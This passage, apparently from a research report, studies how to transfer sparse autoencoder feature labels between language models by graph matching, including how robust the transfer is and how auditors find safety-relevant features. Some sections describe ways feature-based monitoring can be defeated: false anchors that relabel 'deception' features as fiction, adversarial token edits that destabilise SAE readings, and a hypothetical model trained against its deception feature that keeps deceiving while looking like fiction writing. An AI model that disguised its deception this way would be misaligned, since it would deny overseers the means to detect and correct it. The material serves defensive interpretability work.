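Chen, Merullo and colleagues point out that an SAE moved from a small reference model to a larger model reads and writes only a subspace of the larger model's activations, with at most as many dimensions as the small model's activations. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 2 9B's have 3,584, so an SAE moved from 2B to 9B misses at least 1,280 dimensions.

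A concept missing from the atlas may go unnoticed. The atlas describes every unit of the new model using only concepts it already contains, so an unfamiliar unit gets the closest available description. A frozen shared dictionary has the same problem, since it can represent a new model only with its existing features. Good overall reconstruction is weak evidence that no concept is missing, because a concept active on one token in a million hardly affects the average.

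To look for concepts the reference lacks, one could train an SAE on the target as well, run it on both the target's real activations and those translated from the reference, and list the features that fire only on the real ones. The list would be long at first, because even a map fitted on nine kinds of text left about half the variance unexplained. Refitting the map with more texts on which the listed features fire should remove many that the original texts merely covered badly. The features that remain are the best candidates, and people would have to label them in the target.

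## When some anchors are wrong by accident

Nearly every estimate so far has assumed that all anchors are correct. But people and machines mislabel features, and a wrong anchor can become a witness for false pairs. The damage depends on how many anchors are wrong and whether the errors follow the structure of the graph.

### How often labels are wrong

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested machine-written labels on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic script, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. The labels described features from SAEs with 16,384 features on Google's Gemma-3-27B. Karne chose features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it and whose labels described a topic or meaning. This table gives the share of cases in which such a feature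 didn't fire on another version of the same sentence:

| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Choosing features that fire in English and Russian favours those two languages, so it probably exaggerates the gap between them and Serbian. But it can't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts. Labels written by a second language model gave nearly the same ratio between the scripts.

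Karne also examined 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the texts that activated the feature most strongly, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept even partly. In the other cases, the feature had fired on English and Russian sentences that weren't about its label. For example, a feature labelled "news and politics" fired on a sentence about suspected bird flu in Croatia and Denmark. One person did this check, and only on misses, so 92% is not an accuracy rate for labels in general. The check does show that a label can fit the texts someone wrote it from without describing other texts that activate the feature.

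People can use good labels quite reliably. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read machine-written descriptions of features and predicted whether a feature would fire on a passage. Their combined predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages, and in all three errors the feature fired when they had predicted it would not. However, these features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so this result is close to a best case.

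Other studies measure how often judges agree. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were, and their ratings were within one point of each other 92.5% of the time. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators' predictions of when features would fire matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. These figures suggest that a machine can often replace a human judge. They don't show that the labels are right, because both judges can overlook the same thing, such as how a feature behaves in a language that nobody tested.

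### Accurate labels that fit several features

An anchor is a correspondence between two features, and even an accurate label may not be specific enough to establish one. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled in two language models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

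Suppose two dictionaries both contained these 722 features, and someone randomly paired features that had the same label. Each label would produce one correct pair on average, however many features shared it. With 235 distinct labels, that makes an average of 235 correct pairs out of 722, or 33%, even if every label were accurate. A single layer would have fewer duplicates, because many of the repeated labels belong to features in different layers, but ten features in one layer share the label "she".

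Conversely, two features may be correctly paired even though both have the same misleading label. Graph matching can't fix that label, because it corrects only how features are paired.

### How many correct anchors outweigh the errors

In *Graph Matching with Partially-Correct Seeds*, Yu, Xu and Lin (2021) assume that every feature has a proposed match and that a fraction β of these matches is correct, but nobody knows which ones. The wrong matches are random and independent of the edges in both graphs.

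Their simplest algorithm treats all n proposed matches as anchors and counts the witnesses for every candidate pair. It accepts the pair with the most witnesses, removes those two features, and repeats. To see how many matches must be correct, compare true and false pairs:

1. A correct anchor is a witness for a true pair with probability ps² and for a false pair with probability p²s². A wrong anchor is a witness for either kind with probability p²s².
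2. A false pair therefore has about np²s² witnesses on average, and a true pair has about βnp(1 − p)s² more.
3. The count for a false pair has a standard deviation of about ps√n. Since there are about n² false pairs, some exceed the average by a few times √(log n) standard deviations.
4. The extra witnesses of a true pair must outweigh this random excess, so βnp(1 − p)s² must be greater than Cps√(n log n), where C is a constant.

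Dividing both sides by p(1 − p)s² gives

βn > C√(n log n) / ((1 − p)s).

The left side is the number of correct anchors, so the number required grows like √(n log n). The density p almost cancels, because a denser graph gives true pairs more extra witnesses but also makes the counts for false pairs vary more.

True pairs also need enough witnesses from correct anchors in the first place, just as they do when all anchors are correct. Yu and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently large n, the algorithm names every feature correctly with high probability if β is at least as large as both

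45 log n / (np(1 − p)²s²) and 30√(log n) / ((1 − p)s√n).

They also simulated graphs with 2,000 to 8,000 nodes. The share of correct anchors needed changed with n as these formulas predict, so the formulas probably give the right growth rate even though their constants are large.

### The requirement for two dictionaries

For 16,384 features, √(n log n) is about 400, or 2.4% of the dictionary. With p = 0.01 and s = 0.8, the constants raise the second bound to 92%. The first bound is 425%, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this dictionary.

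For a million features with the same p and s, the bounds are 10% and 14%, so about 141,000 correct matches are enough. Much of this requirement comes from the method of proof. By a rough calculation, every true pair would have more witnesses than every false pair at about 2%, or 20,000 correct matches.

If every anchor were correct and the other features had no proposed match, witness counting would need only about 2,150 anchors for the same million features. In this setting, the requirement grows like log n. Unmatched features add no noise, whereas 980,000 wrong matches give every false pair about 64 witnesses on average. Someone with 2,150 verified anchors is therefore better off leaving the other features unmatched than guessing their matches, unless a reasonable share of the guesses is likely to be right.

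Noise is a smaller problem with 16,384 features, because a false pair has only about one witness on average even if every feature has a proposed match. With a cut-off of 12 witnesses, only about 0.4 false pairs in the whole dictionary would pass. The expected number of true pairs that pass depends on β:

| Share correct | Correct matches supplied | True pairs with at least 12 witnesses |
|---|---|---|
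| 20% | 3,277 | 16,250 |
| 10% | 1,638 | 7,700 |
| 5% | 819 | 430 |
| 2.4% | 400 | 6 |

If only 5% of the proposed matches were correct, the algorithm would end up with about 430 pairs, nearly all of them true. In a random graph, that might be enough to start percolation, which takes 410 anchors by the cautious estimate and could then name most of the other features.

Real errors are likely to do more harm. People usually mistake a feature for a similar one, and similar features share neighbours. The topic invented earlier has 200 features, and 30% of its pairs have an edge in the parent graph. A wrong anchor inside this topic has a 5.8% chance of being a witness for a given false pair there, 900 times the chance across the whole dictionary. If the errors also follow a pattern, such as swapping two parallel families of features, they can reinforce one another. Yu and colleagues' theorem doesn't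 cover such errors, let alone errors chosen to do harm.

### Using anchors two steps away

In sparse graphs, most true pairs have few direct witnesses, so Yu and colleagues also count two-step witnesses. These are anchors whose two features are each exactly two edges from the corresponding feature of the candidate pair.

In the sparse example with 16,384 features, p = 0.001 and s = 0.8, suppose 20% of the proposed matches are correct. On average, these correct matches give a true pair about 2 direct witnesses but about 22 two-step witnesses. A false pair has about 2 two-step witnesses, so true and false pairs are easy to tell apart.

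But wrong anchors can give a false pair more two-step witnesses than they give a true pair, because the false pair's features have more neighbours. This can happen when features keep more of their edges in one copy than in the other, and it doesn't happen with direct witnesses. The effect grows with density and disappears when s = 1. Choosing pairs greedily gives some protection, because a feature with many neighbours in one copy usually has many in the other too. Its true pair then has even more witnesses than the false pair, so the algorithm accepts the true pair first.

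Yu and colleagues prove that two-step counting recovers every match under certain conditions, including np² ≤ 1/log n and nps² ≥ 128 log n. For 16,384 features, the first condition requires p to be at most 0.0025, but the second requires it to be at least 0.076 even with perfect copies. With s = 0.8, a dictionary would need at least about 300 million features to meet both. The theorem therefore doesn't cover realistic sizes, where the evidence for the method's advantage comes from direct calculation and experiments.

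### Waiting before accepting a match

Ordinary percolation can't undo a wrong anchor. NoisySeeds, an algorithm from 2015, avoids this problem by using the supplied anchors only as evidence for other pairs. It accepts a pair, even a supplied one, only once enough other pairs support it.

NoisySeeds has a guarantee for very sparse graphs. With a threshold of r = 2, it matches all but a vanishing share of features if p is somewhat below n^(−5/6) and

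β ≥ 1/(2n²p²s⁴).

For 16,384 features, n^(−5/6) corresponds to about five neighbours per feature in the parent graph. With s = 0.8, β would then need to be about 5%. But about 17% of features in such a graph have fewer than two shared neighbours, so a threshold of 2 would still leave many unmatched.

The best threshold r also varies from graph to graph, so someone matching features wouldn't know it in advance. Yu and colleagues tested random graphs with 10,000 nodes and s = 0.9. NoisySeeds worked best with r = 3 when nodes had about ten neighbours in the parent graph, and with r = 2 when they had about four. In the sparser graphs, its accuracy levelled off at 80% to 90% even after repeated runs, because about 10% of the true pairs had only one shared neighbour. Repeated two-step counting came close to 100% and needed no threshold.

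Hubs make it harder to choose a fixed threshold. On a Facebook network of 11,621 people at Stanford, false pairs of well-connected people often passed the threshold, and NoisySeeds did poorly even with the best of the three thresholds tested. On internet router networks, where nodes have only about two neighbours on average, many true pairs had only one witness, so they couldn't reach even a threshold of 2. Two-step counting was much more accurate than the other two methods on both kinds of network.

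The errors in all of these experiments were random. The most relevant test for feature labels instead started from the errors of a real matching algorithm. Yu and colleagues used graphs of three-dimensional shapes in different poses, each with roughly 8,000 to 11,000 points. They produced a first matching with an algorithm that uses no anchors, then ran each method for 100 rounds to improve it. Two-step counting ended with more than 80% of the points correct, direct witness counting with around 60%, and NoisySeeds with around 30%. Related errors can therefore be corrected, though nearly every point in these graphs has about six neighbours, unlike the features of an SAE.

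*SPECTRE* (Hayhoe, Barreras and colleagues, 2018) generates all its anchors automatically. It ranks the nodes of each graph by eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes connected to other central nodes. It then pairs each of the top 10 log n nodes in one graph with the nodes in the other graph at the same rank and the ranks just above and below. For 16,384 features, this would give 289 pairs, of which at most 97 could be correct. A strict round of percolation filters the pairs, a looser round extends the result, and the process repeats if it has matched less than three-quarters of the graph.

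When Hayhoe and colleagues aligned the protein networks of two bacteria, 32% of the edges matched, compared with 24% for the best earlier method. But matching edges don't prove that the names are right. In a feature dictionary, the most central features are probably also common and general, so this method gives little evidence about whether rare features would get the right names.

### Anchors with adjustable weights

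The optimisation method SGM keeps its anchors fixed, so it can't drop a wrong one. *Tractable Graph Matching via Soft Seeding* (Fang, Sussman and Lyzinski, 2018) uses anchors only to set the starting weights, which the algorithm can then change. Anchors used this way are called soft seeds.

Soft anchors can also express uncertainty. Someone who is 70% sure that target feature 812 is the buffer-overflow feature can give that pair a starting weight of 0.7 and divide the other 0.3 among the remaining candidates. The weights must add up to 1 for every feature in both dictionaries. The total starting weight on true pairs matters most. If the stated confidences are accurate, a pair with a weight of 0.7 adds only about 0.49 to this total on average, because it is a true pair 70% of the time.

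This weight can come from group labels instead of individual matches. Fang and colleagues simulated pairs of graphs with 300 nodes, an edge density of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between corresponding edges. They divided the nodes into groups, gave the algorithm only each node's group, and weighted all possible matches within a group equally. Each group adds a total weight of 1 to the true pairs, whatever its size.

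With eight groups, accuracy hardly improved on the starting weights. With 13 groups of about 23 nodes each, all 30 runs eventually found the complete matching, and with 35 groups the algorithm found it almost immediately. For features, the groups could be narrow topics. A label such as "plural nouns" would then be useful even if it applied to dozens of features, because it would limit the candidates.

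Fang and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches the true matching in at most two rounds if the starting weight on true pairs exceeds a constant times a quantity slightly larger than √n. The constant is again far too large to be useful. For the simulated graphs, the starting weight would have to be at least 3,880, but the largest possible weight is 300. For the example feature graph with p = 0.01 and s = 0.8, the theorem would apply only above six billion features.

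In the simulations, the number of groups needed rose slowly as the graph grew from 100 to 700 nodes, possibly more slowly than √n. Nobody has tested soft anchors on a graph as sparse as a typical feature graph. Like SGM, the method suits a single topic better than a whole dictionary.

### Verifying a few anchors or collecting many

Suppose someone can either verify anchors carefully or collect many more with less checking, of which a fraction β is correct. If the wrong anchors produce few false witnesses, they are just wasted, and it takes about 1/β times as many less-checked anchors to match the verified ones. If noise from wrong anchors is the main problem, it takes 1/β² times as many, because with M anchors a true pair's extra witnesses grow like βM while the random variation grows like √M, and the ratio of the two has to stay constant.

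With β at one-third, as in the label-matching example, this means three or nine times as many. Careful verification is worthwhile if it multiplies the work per anchor by less than that factor. For 16,384 features with p = 0.01, noise is low, so 4,500 unverified anchors would do about as well as 1,500 verified ones. If p were 0.05, a full set of proposed matches would give every false pair about 26 witnesses, and using unverified anchors would be less efficient.

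These ratios assume random errors. Machine-written labels can all share a mistake, such as describing only how features behave in English, and collecting more of them doesn't average it out. It helps to check a random sample before choosing. Checking 100 machine-labeled anchors estimates β to within about ten percentage points, and reading the errors shows whether they tend to fall within the same topics.

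Most projects will probably combine the two. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reused 61,521 existing machine-written labels, but when it compared the outputs of different models, it rewrote the labels of the 200 features that differed most.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic way to choose what to check. Three language models explain each feature, and three measures score the explanations. Experts then judge a small set of features, and a classifier extends their judgments to the rest of a 16,384-feature dictionary. The system recommends checking typical features first, then borderline ones, then those on which several classifiers disagree. Kim and colleagues use agreement between the explanations as a sign of reliability, but warn that the language models may share biases.

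Witness counts provide a separate signal of whether an anchor is correct. If 20% of the proposed matches in the example dictionary were correct, a correct match would have about 22 witnesses and a wrong one about one. An algorithm could therefore discard most of the wrong matches and leave experts to check the pairs with intermediate counts. Rare features need checking whatever their counts, because even a correct match may have few witnesses. If a label will be used to monitor or change a model's behaviour, someone also has to verify the description, because even a large number of easily obtained anchors can't show that it is correct.

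## When an adversary chooses the anchors or alters the features

Correct anchors usually outweigh random errors, because those errors rarely reinforce each other. But an adversary who wants a feature misnamed can place false anchors where their effects add up. An adversary could also supply correct anchors that give little information, or change the feature graph. Theorists have guarantees against all three threats, but most of these guarantees hold only with far more than 16,384 features.

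### Correct anchors that give little information

The estimate of 1,500 anchors for the dictionary of 16,384 features (p = 0.01, s = 0.8) assumed a random sample, which leaves about one feature without a witness for its true match. An adversary who chooses the anchors can leave hundreds of features without one, even if every anchor is correct. For any 360 features, about 1,590 others have no shared edge to any of them, so picking all 1,500 anchors from those others leaves all 360 without a witness. A rough count of the possible choices suggests that no set of 1,500 anchors can do this to more than about 900 features.

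Percolation is easier to stop. With a threshold of four witnesses, 60 random anchors are usually enough to name almost the whole dictionary, because about ten features have, by chance, four of the anchors as shared neighbours. An adversary could prevent percolation from starting by replacing one anchor in each of these groups of four without creating another such group.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient random graph matching via degree profiles*, proved that an algorithm can overcome badly chosen anchors if there are enough of them. In the notation used here, any set of

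m ≥ 96 log n / (ps²)

correct anchors is enough, whoever chose them, provided that p is at most 1/30 and n(ps²)² is at least 6,144 (log n)². The algorithm has two rounds:

1. Count the witnesses for every candidate pair and keep the pairs with at least half the number expected for a true pair. Choose the one-to-one naming that contains as many of these pairs as possible.
2. Treat every match in that naming as an anchor, count the witnesses again, and accept the n pairs with the most.

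The adversary can always choose anchors that leave a few features with too few witnesses, so the first round can't be perfect. But leaving many features short at once would take many independent coincidences. For a fixed set of m anchors, the chance of more than 192 log n/(ps²) errors is at most 2n^(−2m). There are at most nᵐ sets to choose from, so the chance that any of them causes that many errors is at most 2n^(−m). The second round therefore starts with nearly all the matches correct.

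Ding and colleagues needed this result because their algorithm finds its own anchors among features with unusually many neighbours. Those anchors depend on the same edges the algorithm uses afterwards, so theorems about random anchors don't cover them. The same problem arises when people verify whichever features are easiest to find, so the guarantee is useful even without an adversary.

The number of anchors grows at the same rate as for a random sample, with a larger constant. But the conditions require about 2.6 billion features, even with perfect copies and the highest permitted density. For the example dictionary, the formula gives about 146,000 anchors, nine times the number of features. A second round is still useful at this size. Even if the first round misnamed 900 features, a true pair would have about 99 witnesses on average in the second, compared with about one for a false pair.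 Features with only a handful of shared neighbours are less protected, because most of those neighbours could be among the 900.

### False anchors

An adversary can easily defeat one round of witness counting. Suppose every feature in the example has a proposed match and nearly all the matches are correct. A typical feature u has 105 shared neighbours, all of them witnesses for its true match. To swap the names of u and another feature v, an adversary can swap the matches of 53 of u's shared neighbours with those of 53 of v's. The true match for u then has 52 witnesses and the false one has at least 53. This takes 106 wrong anchors, or 0.65% of the dictionary. If the errors were random, they could make up 80% of the proposed matches and most features would still be named correctly.

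This is why worst-case guarantees for a single round tolerate only a vanishing share of wrong anchors in sparse graphs. The adversary needs about as many false anchors as a feature has shared neighbours. That number is nps², or a share ps² of all the features, and this share goes to zero if the graphs get sparser as they grow.

The guarantee Ding and colleagues prove for their second round is even stricter. With k wrong matches, there are up to nᵏ ways to place them. For any one placement, the chance of a wrong result is at most about e^(−nps²/8), so the proof can rule out a wrong result for every placement only if k is below about nps²/(16 log n). In the example this limit is 0.7, so the proof doesn't allow even one wrong anchor. The proof's other conditions fail in the example even if every anchor is correct.

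In January 2021, Yu and colleagues called the existing worst-case guarantees pessimistic for this reason and studied random errors instead. Later that year, *Exact Matching of Random Graphs with Constant Correlation* (Mao, Rudelson and Tikhomirov, 2021) presented a method for sparse graphs that tolerates a constant fraction of wrong matches, even if an adversary chose them.

Repeating the matching makes such a result plausible. In the example with 106 wrong anchors, the first round misnames u and v, but it also corrects all 106 wrong matches, because each of those features still has about 104 witnesses for its true match. The second round then gives u and v their correct names. In a random graph, repeated rounds remove the adversary's errors whether they are concentrated on a few features or spread over many.

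*Seeded graph matching for the correlated Gaussian Wigner model* (Araya, Braun and Tyagi, 2022) proves a similar result for graphs in which every pair of nodes has a weight, as in a table of cosines between features. The algorithm scores each candidate pair by multiplying the two features' weights to each anchor and adding up the products. It then builds a one-to-one naming greedily from the highest scores and repeats the process using that naming as the anchors. If the share of wrong starting matches is below some small constant, the algorithm finds the true naming in a number of rounds proportional to log n, even if an adversary chose the errors. When the starting matches don't depend on the graphs, on the order of √(n log n) correct matches are enough to find it in one round, as Yu and colleagues found for random errors in unweighted graphs.

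Both repeated methods start from a proposed match for every feature, and most of those matches are correct. Someone with only 1,500 anchors is in a weaker position. A true pair has only 9.6 witnesses on average, so ten well-placed false anchors can rename a typical feature in the first round. Later rounds can undo this if most of the other names are right. The theorem of Mao and colleagues also holds only for a narrow range of densities. For 16,384 features, no density qualifies unless a constant in the proof is below about 1.9. They don't specify the constant, but describe it as sufficiently large.

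### Six false anchors that swap two families

Repetition fails when the wrong names fit the graph as well as the right ones. An invented example has 20 topics, such as medicine and money. For each topic, the dictionary has one feature for lying to a user about it and one for a fictional character lying about it. All the features for lying to a user have edges to one another, and so do all the features for fictional characters lying. Each feature also has an edge to its topic, and there are no other edges. The reference and target graphs are identical.

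All 20 topic features are correct anchors. People have also correctly verified both lying features for two of the topics. An adversary then adds six false anchors by exchanging the user and fictional features for three other topics. These are the witness counts for the unnamed feature "lying to a user about medicine":

| Candidate in the target | Correct anchors only | With six false anchors |
|---|---|---|
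| Lying to a user about medicine | 3 | 3 |
| Fictional character lying about medicine | 1 | 4 |
| Lying to a user about money | 2 | 2 |
| Fictional character lying about money | 0 | 3 |

The fictional feature now wins. The same happens for all 15 topics without verified lying features, so six false anchors give 30 features the wrong names. In the next round, each of the four correctly verified lying features has 19 witnesses for the wrong match and two for the right one, so these features get the wrong names too. The final naming has no edge disagreements, so nobody could find the error by checking how well the edges fit.

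Random errors seldom do this. If the six false anchors pointed to unrelated features elsewhere in the dictionary, a wrong candidate would typically gain at most one witness, too few to beat three. Even if the errors stayed within the same six features, only 36 of the 265 ways to give each feature another's name would swap the families. In the rest, at least one false anchor stays within its own family and supports the correct side.

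More anchors on lying features would help, and so would anchors that distinguish the families. Suppose "novels", "films" and "stage dialogue" have edges to all the fictional features and none of the others. If all three are correct anchors, the one-to-one naming with the most witnesses is the true one again, despite the six false anchors. Real families are unlikely to be perfectly symmetrical, so such features probably exist, and they are worth verifying wherever confusing two families would be dangerous. It also helps to record who supplied each anchor and to repeat the matching once per person, leaving out that person's anchors. If removing one person's six anchors renames 30 features, someone should check those six again.

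### Corrupt features

An adversary who can't tamper with the anchors might change the graph. Ameen and Hajek (2023) studied two versions of this threat in *Robust Graph Matching when Nodes are Corrupt*, both with a fraction γ of the nodes corrupt.

In the weak version, a random set of nodes has all its edges redrawn at random. No method can match these nodes better than by guessing, because their edges no longer contain any information about who they are. The rest can still be matched. One method looks for the largest partial naming in which every named feature has at least k shared edges with other named features, where k is √(log n), or about 3 for 16,384 features. Corrupt features fail this test, so the method leaves them out. When the corruption affects only one graph, it finds and matches all the others if

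nps² > log n / (1 − γ).

When 10% of the features are corrupt, the required shared degree rises only from 9.7 to 10.8. But the method has to search an enormous number of partial namings, and the usual fast algorithms did much worse than this limit in simulations.

In the strong version, the adversary sees both graphs, chooses which nodes to corrupt and rewires their edges at will. It could swap all the edges of two features, which produces the same graph as swapping their names, so no method can detect the change from the graphs alone. Ameen and Hajek prove that when a fraction γ of the features is corrupt in only one graph, some adversary can make at least about γ/2 of any sizeable matching wrong. If 10% of the features are corrupt, at least about 5% of the names can be wrong, with no indication of which ones.

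Most of the names can still be right. If only one graph is corrupt, the naming with the most shared edges gets at least a share α of the features right when

γ < s(1 − α²)/4,

provided that the average degree is a large enough multiple of log n. With s = 0.8, this guarantees 97% correct names when 1% of the features are corrupt, 86% when 5% are, and 70% when 10% are. Corruption in only one graph is a reasonable assumption when the reference is an old, trusted dictionary and the target comes from a new model.

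A second theorem covers graphs whose density stays constant as they grow. It guarantees 90% correct names in the example dictionary with up to about five corrupt features, compared with about 620 under the first formula. A single dictionary doesn't belong to either regime, so neither number is a safe basis for planning. Both theorems also assume unlimited computing time.

*Robust Random Graph Matching in Dense Graphs* (Li, 2025) proves a guarantee for a fast algorithm on graphs with normally distributed weights. An adversary may change all the weights within a block of features in each graph, but not those between the block and the rest. The algorithm still finds the whole naming if the number of features in the block is small compared with n/(log n)²⁰, where n is the total number of features. For 16,384 features, that quantity is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and it doesn't exceed one feature until n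 is around 10³⁹. The theorem improves how the tolerated corruption grows with n, but it offers no protection to any real dictionary.

The algorithm starts by removing some rows and columns from the tables of weights, which limits the altered block's influence. Like Mossel and Xu's anchor-free method, it then tries every possible set of matches for a fixed number of features. This search takes most of the running time, and a few correct anchors could make it unnecessary.

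Earlier fast methods based on eigenvectors or on neighbours' degrees are fragile. Li notes that connecting every pair of nodes within an arbitrary group of about √n nodes, in both graphs, seems to be enough to defeat them. For 16,384 features, that is a group of about 128. A topic whose features all fire together could have a similar effect without any adversary.

Less is known about scattered changes to edges. *Strong Detection Threshold for Correlated Erdős-Rényi Graphs with Constant Average Degree* (2025) studies an easier problem, telling whether two sparse graphs are related at all. It reports that a test based on the densest part of the shared graph still works when the number of changed edges grows more slowly than n. It is an open question whether the tree-counting test can be made equally robust. The best anchor-free matching algorithms also compare trees, so relying on them would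 be unwise where someone may have tampered with the graph.

### Rankings and trimming

One can rank the target's features as candidates for a single feature of interest instead of naming every feature. A ranking method is consistent for a type of random graph if its error approaches the lowest achievable error as the graphs grow. In *Vertex Nomination, Consistent Estimation, and Adversarial Modification*, Agterberg, Park and colleagues (2020) describe an adversary who tries to change the graphs until they no longer belong to a type for which the method is consistent. The method still produces a ranked list, but the correct match may be far down it. They also show that one can't measure how much harm the changes have done without knowing the true matches. One therefore has to keep some verified anchors out of the matching to test the result.

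Their main example used two networks from a high school. One recorded contacts among 156 students and the other recorded Facebook friendships among 134, with 82 students in both. They gave the method ten random anchors and averaged the results over 500 such sets. When the Facebook network included the 52 students who weren't in the contact network, fewer students had their true match near the top of the list, at every list length considered. Nodes without counterparts caused this drop without any tampering, and SAE dictionaries have many features without counterparts.

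Trimming is meant to remove the contaminated part of a network before the ranking. It is modelled on the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. In experiments, it recovered much of the lost performance. But Agterberg and colleagues couldn't prove that it works, because the choice of what to trim depends on the same edges that the ranking uses. The results also varied widely from one set of ten anchors to another, so a good average doesn't guarantee a good result for the one set a practitioner has.

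The first trimming method was designed for one kind of contamination, in which certain groups of nodes gain or lose edges. *Adversarial contamination of networks in the setting of vertex nomination* (Peyman, Tang and Lyzinski, 2022) instead trims a statistical model fitted to the network. This approach can also handle diffuse noise of unknown form, and it did better than trimming the network directly in several simulations. Any trimming could remove a rare safety-relevant feature, because a feature with few neighbours can look like an outlier. Important features should be exempt from trimming, or someone should at least review what the method removed.

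### Small changes to the input

Edges based on firing together and labels based on activating texts both depend on stable SAE readings. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this stability on SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. They compared the most active features before and after changing a single token in a short text. When they chose the token to change these features as much as possible, only about 20% to 30% of the original features remained among the most active.

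Ordinary edits also changed which features were active. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the features active before and after overlapped by only 66% to 73%. However, the synonyms never switched off the features that had been most active, so a text's strongest features are more stable than its full list of active features.

The model's own activations changed much less. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise broad properties of a text, such as whether it was harmful. After the damaging changes, the share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The information was still in the activations, but the SAE had described it with different features. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE readings may be unsuitable for monitoring unless someone finds a way to filter out the unstable part.

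These tests probably overstate the problem for long documents. Most of the texts had between 5 and 30 tokens, so one token was a substantial part of the input, and the readings came from a single position at the end. A feature graph also averages over many texts. Ordinary instability would mainly remove edges and lower s, and the estimate from two training runs would partly detect this if each run used different wordings of the same texts. Deliberate changes, however, can push many readings in the same direction, so the texts used to build the graph should come from a source that the suspected adversary doesn't control. For monitoring, a probe on the raw activations is a sensible second check.

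### Training that changes what a feature looks like

A feature graph can also change without an outside adversary. Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training whenever its "deception" feature is active. The model may learn to deceive less, or it may keep deceiving while its activations change so that deception looks like fiction writing to anyone reading the features. This resembles the strong version of corruption, because the training responds to the same feature that people are watching. The theorems show that such a change could be undetectable from the graph, but they can't show how likely it is.

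A typical feature in the example dictionary would have to lose about half of its 105 shared neighbours and gain a similar number of another feature's before witness counting favoured the wrong name. The penalty acts on the feature's activity, and there is no obvious reason it would change the edges in such a specific way. But a rare feature with four shared neighbours would have to exchange only two or three, so rare safety-relevant features are the easiest to confuse, whether by chance, malice or training.

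Checking a feature's effects on the output may reveal a disguise that the texts activating it don't. Hoang and colleagues cite work in which selecting features by their activations missed some that had the desired effect on the output. For example, one could remove a feature labelled "fictional deception" while the model answers factual questions. If the answers become more honest, the label is probably wrong.

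This check works better for features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in. Their effects more often have a regular structure, although they usually span several directions. The effects of features involved in copying vary so much that an unexpected effect is weak evidence of a disguise.

If developers train a model against a labelled feature and then use the same feature to judge the result, a low reading could mean either that the behaviour is gone or that it now depends on other features. They can reduce this ambiguity by keeping some verified features and test texts out of training, then training a new SAE and matching it to the old one.

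## Finding the safety-relevant features and checking the match

An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents deception or fraud may need only twenty features from a dictionary of 16,384. Mislabeled verb-tense features would not affect the audit. The auditor needs a short list of candidates for each of the twenty, and a way to check whether the chosen candidate is right.

### Ranking candidates for one feature

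Vertex nomination ranks the target's features as candidates for a single feature of interest. It suits this task because people have to inspect only the top of the list. Lyzinski, Levin and Priebe (2017), in *On consistent vertex nomination schemes*, measure success by the level-k error, the probability that the true match is missing from the first k places. If an expert has time to inspect ten candidates, the level-10 error is the relevant one.

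The best possible method ranks the target features by their probability of being the true match. Calculating those probabilities requires knowing the random process that produced the two graphs, which nobody knows for a real model, so this method serves as a benchmark. Another method is level-k consistent if its level-k error approaches the benchmark's as the graphs grow. On sufficiently correlated random graphs, choosing the naming with the fewest edge disagreements is consistent even for k = 1, and it puts the true match first with probability approaching 1.

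A consistent method can still fail. If the two graphs are unrelated, every method is consistent, because even the best one can only guess. If 20 target features are statistically interchangeable, no method can do better than listing them in random order, and a shortlist of five will include the right one at most 25% of the time.

Lyzinski and colleagues also prove that no method is consistent for every kind of graph. For any method, there are graphs on which it almost always leaves the true match off the shortlist, although the best method would rarely do so. This remains true as the graphs grow, unless the shortlist grows as fast as the target. By contrast, some ordinary classifiers approach the lowest achievable error on any distribution with enough data. A ranking method that worked on one model's dictionary may therefore fail on another's, so the auditor has to test it on the dictionaries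 at hand.

### Starting from nearby anchors

Patsolic, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Vertex Nomination Via Seeded Graph Matching*, search only the part of the target where the match is likely to be:

1. In the reference, find the anchors within a set distance of the feature of interest, such as two edges.
2. In each graph, keep only the features within a set distance of those anchors.
3. Match the two smaller graphs by repeated runs of SGM, and rank the candidates by how often the runs choose them, as in the earlier test on the Enron emails.

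In simulations with 300 nodes and one to nine anchors, the true match ranked higher with more anchors, as long as the graphs were correlated enough. Results were less predictable on real networks. Patsolic and colleagues searched for each of the 82 students who appear in both of the high-school networks described earlier, using one nearby anchor at a time. Depending on the anchor, the true match could rank first or lower than in a random ordering. For four students, no single anchor within two edges could work, because the method never searched the part of the target network that contained the true match.

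Patsolic and colleagues also tried larger sets of anchors for one student. Going from one anchor to three improved the ranking, but adding more sometimes made it worse. They suspect that a good anchor has similar relations in both networks, but they leave the question open. With SAE features, the earlier comparison of two training runs can show in advance what share of each feature's edges recurs.

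In the example dictionary (16,384 features, p = 0.01, s = 0.8), a few nearby anchors can be enough to identify a feature. Suppose five of the feature's neighbours in the reference are anchors. Its true match has a 94% chance of having edges to at least three of them in the target, while the expected number of other features with three or more is only 0.08. Twenty features would therefore need at most 100 anchors, compared with 1,500 to name the whole dictionary by witness counting. Percolation might also name the whole dictionary with about 100, but it relies on a long chain of unverified matches.

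Someone still has to find these anchors by locating each neighbour's counterpart in the target. But the feature of interest has about 131 neighbours in the reference, so the auditor can choose the five that are easiest to find with labelled examples. These five should come from different topics, because if they all belonged to the invented topic with 200 features and 30% density, about 18 other features from that topic would also have edges to at least three of them.

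### What 99% accuracy leaves out

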